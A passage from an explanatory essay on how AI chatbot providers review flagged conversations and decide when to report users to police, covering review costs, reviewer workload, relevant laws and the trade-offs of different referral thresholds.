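The published saving of 71% over the best older rule is misleading because the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving the error out of the losses and then by subtracting its cost. At the prices in the study, an error costs about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80, more than twice the published total. Adding the costs of the reviews and the missed errors gives a saving of 43% over the older rule and only 7% over never reviewing anything.

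The second model is still clearly better than the older rule at choosing cases. About 70% of the decisions it sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 35% under the older rule, but it missed 12 more errors. That trade is worthwhile if a review costs almost two-thirds as much as an error, as Bachar and colleagues assumed. They calculated the cost of errors from customers lost, and a company deciding whether to read a possible murder plan would need very different cost estimates.

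On a set of short videos, the published cost fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o-mini but hardly changed for two open models. Bachar and colleagues also had the language model reason before it answered, but they left those results out because reasoning raised the model's confidence and made it less reliable as a measure.

### The work of reading

The classifier in the earlier base-rate example produces 10,095 flags a day from 10 million prompts, and 95 of them are correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the company needs about 841 hours of reading a day. With six hours of reading per shift, it needs 140 reviewers on duty every day, or about 196 on staff if each works five days a week. They would spend almost nine hours reading for every harmful prompt they found.

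Five minutes is also very little time for a case like the ones above. The Brazilian conversations ran for two months.

A modest shortage of staff creates long delays. Suppose the company can provide only 800 of the 841 hours of work needed each day. The backlog grows by 41 hours a day, and after a month a new flag waits about a day and a half if reviewers take cases in order. Sorting cases by urgency helps the most urgent ones, but only if the software recognises them.

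OpenAI appears to have had this problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One former member, whom the article calls Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living, a comparison the woman in Florida had also made as a user.

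Hiring more reviewers is one solution, but better detectors save more time. In the base-rate example, a good second check would leave about 100 flags, or about eight hours of reading, but would miss five of the 95 harmful prompts. OpenAI reported a smaller real improvement in November 2026, when it released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A reviewer could do the same job in about half the time and see far fewer innocent family photographs.

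Outside testers reported that reviewers at one company confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, and that one in four flagged cases at another company led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, but both are much higher than the precision of about 1% in the base-rate example.

Some responses need no reviewer at first. OpenAI is adding a warning and a 24-hour pause in ChatGPT access for users who look for abuse material. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI also plans to have ChatGPT automatically end a chat when someone is fixating on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

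### What the law allows and requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require the provider to do so. Congress wrote the law in 1986 with email and telephone companies in mind, so how it applies to chatbots is still debatable.

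A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, roughly 300 times its daily rate of police referrals in the third quarter. A known abuse image is usually illegal whatever the user intended, so these reports rarely require anyone to predict what a person will do.

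Even here, US law does not require providers to search for the material. If it did, courts could treat the provider as an agent of the government, which normally needs a warrant to search private messages. Defendants could then try to exclude the evidence. A law that made AI companies scan every chat for threats could raise the same problem.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime must be likely but need not be imminent, so the threshold is lower than OpenAI's. It is unclear how far this duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

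Canada has considered a duty to report since Tumbler Ridge. Solomon told BetaKit that a law forcing companies to report threats would fit the light regulation he favours. Owen and Hayes urged the government to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law. The Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four popular chatbots in May and June 2026 against the harms that Canada's online safety legislation addresses, and found that about a third of the attacks produced harmful content.

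On 3 December 2026, 21 US prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports the prosecutors' complaint that OpenAI has no mandatory policy to alert the police. OpenAI describes such reports as its practice, but it can change that practice at any time.

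The prosecutors also want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent. The user could not end the protocol by saying the conversation is role-play. This would rule out an obvious excuse, but a novelist whose character plans a shooting could also be unable to end it.

A legal duty would also change how reviewers behave. If a company could be fined for every threat it fails to report but not for reporting an innocent person, its safest course would be to report everybody. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", though she accepted that AI gives people new access to information that could help them kill.

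### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold for reporting catches more real plans for violence, but each additional one comes with more wrongful reports than the last. In an invented example, reviewers sort 5,000 escalated cases by the strength of the evidence, and 160 of the users are actually planning violence.

| Evidence required for a referral | Referrals | Real plans reported | People wrongly reported |
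|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate or strong | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |
| Any | 5,000 | 160 | 4,840 |

Lowering the threshold for contacting the police from strong to moderate evidence catches 40 more plans, but also sends the police to 760 more innocent people, or 19 for each additional plan caught. Lowering it again to weak evidence catches the last 20 plans, but sends the police to 199 more innocent people for each one. Someone can reasonably accept the first change and reject the second.

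The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best evidence for a lower threshold for calling the police. OpenAI's software had flagged the user and its employees had discussed calling the police, so they needed only a rule that let them do it, not a better classifier or more surveillance. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, but a visit would have been a very small burden compared with the deaths of eight people.

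Other attackers have also used chatbots to plan violence. ASIS International cites the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old used a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan, then stabbed three classmates in May 2025. These cases less directly support lowering the threshold for calling the police, because if no reviewer saw the conversations, better detection would have mattered more.

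Referrals may also have saved lives. Ivannikova (2026), in the Russian weekly *Argumenty i Fakty*, credits ChatGPT's safety systems with helping to prevent a murder after a man described in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend. But prevention is hard to prove, because some people who describe a killing would never have committed one.

The case for a higher threshold starts from that uncertainty. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm, and that a low threshold could flag a writer working on a fictional murder plot. Human reviewers can read the surrounding manuscript, but they cannot question the user or search a home for weapons. The police can, which is one reason to involve them, but they may also arrive armed at the home of someone who was joking.

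None of the three people in Brazil, San Francisco and Florida has been shown to have been wrongly reported. But the man in Brazil spent 54 days in custody before any court had decided whether he was guilty, on evidence that, according to his lawyer, left out half the conversation. OpenAI chose to send the report, but could not control what the FBI or the Brazilian police did with it.

Fear of being reported to the police may also stop people from asking for help. Many people have violent thoughts that frighten them, and they may tell a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone else. If they expect to be reported, they may say nothing, or move to a model that runs on their own computer and has no reviewers. The chatbot then couldn't calm them or direct them to a doctor. There is much less evidence of this effect than of missed attacks. The Florida woman's diary and the Brazilian man's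 question about his urges show that people do use chatbots this way, but they don't show how many would stop if they feared a report.

The harm from a wrongful report depends largely on who responds. Evidence too weak to justify sending armed police might justify contacting a crisis team, which the prosecutors' letter allows as an alternative, or someone the user has chosen. A company could require strong evidence before contacting the police and moderate evidence before contacting a crisis team. In the invented example, the additional 760 innocent people would then get a visit from a mental health worker, which could still be frightening and would still expose a private conversation.

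Companies are freest to end the chat or ban the account, because no outsider learns what the user wrote. For the same reason, these responses don't warn a possible victim. OpenAI had already responded this way to the Tumbler Ridge attacker.
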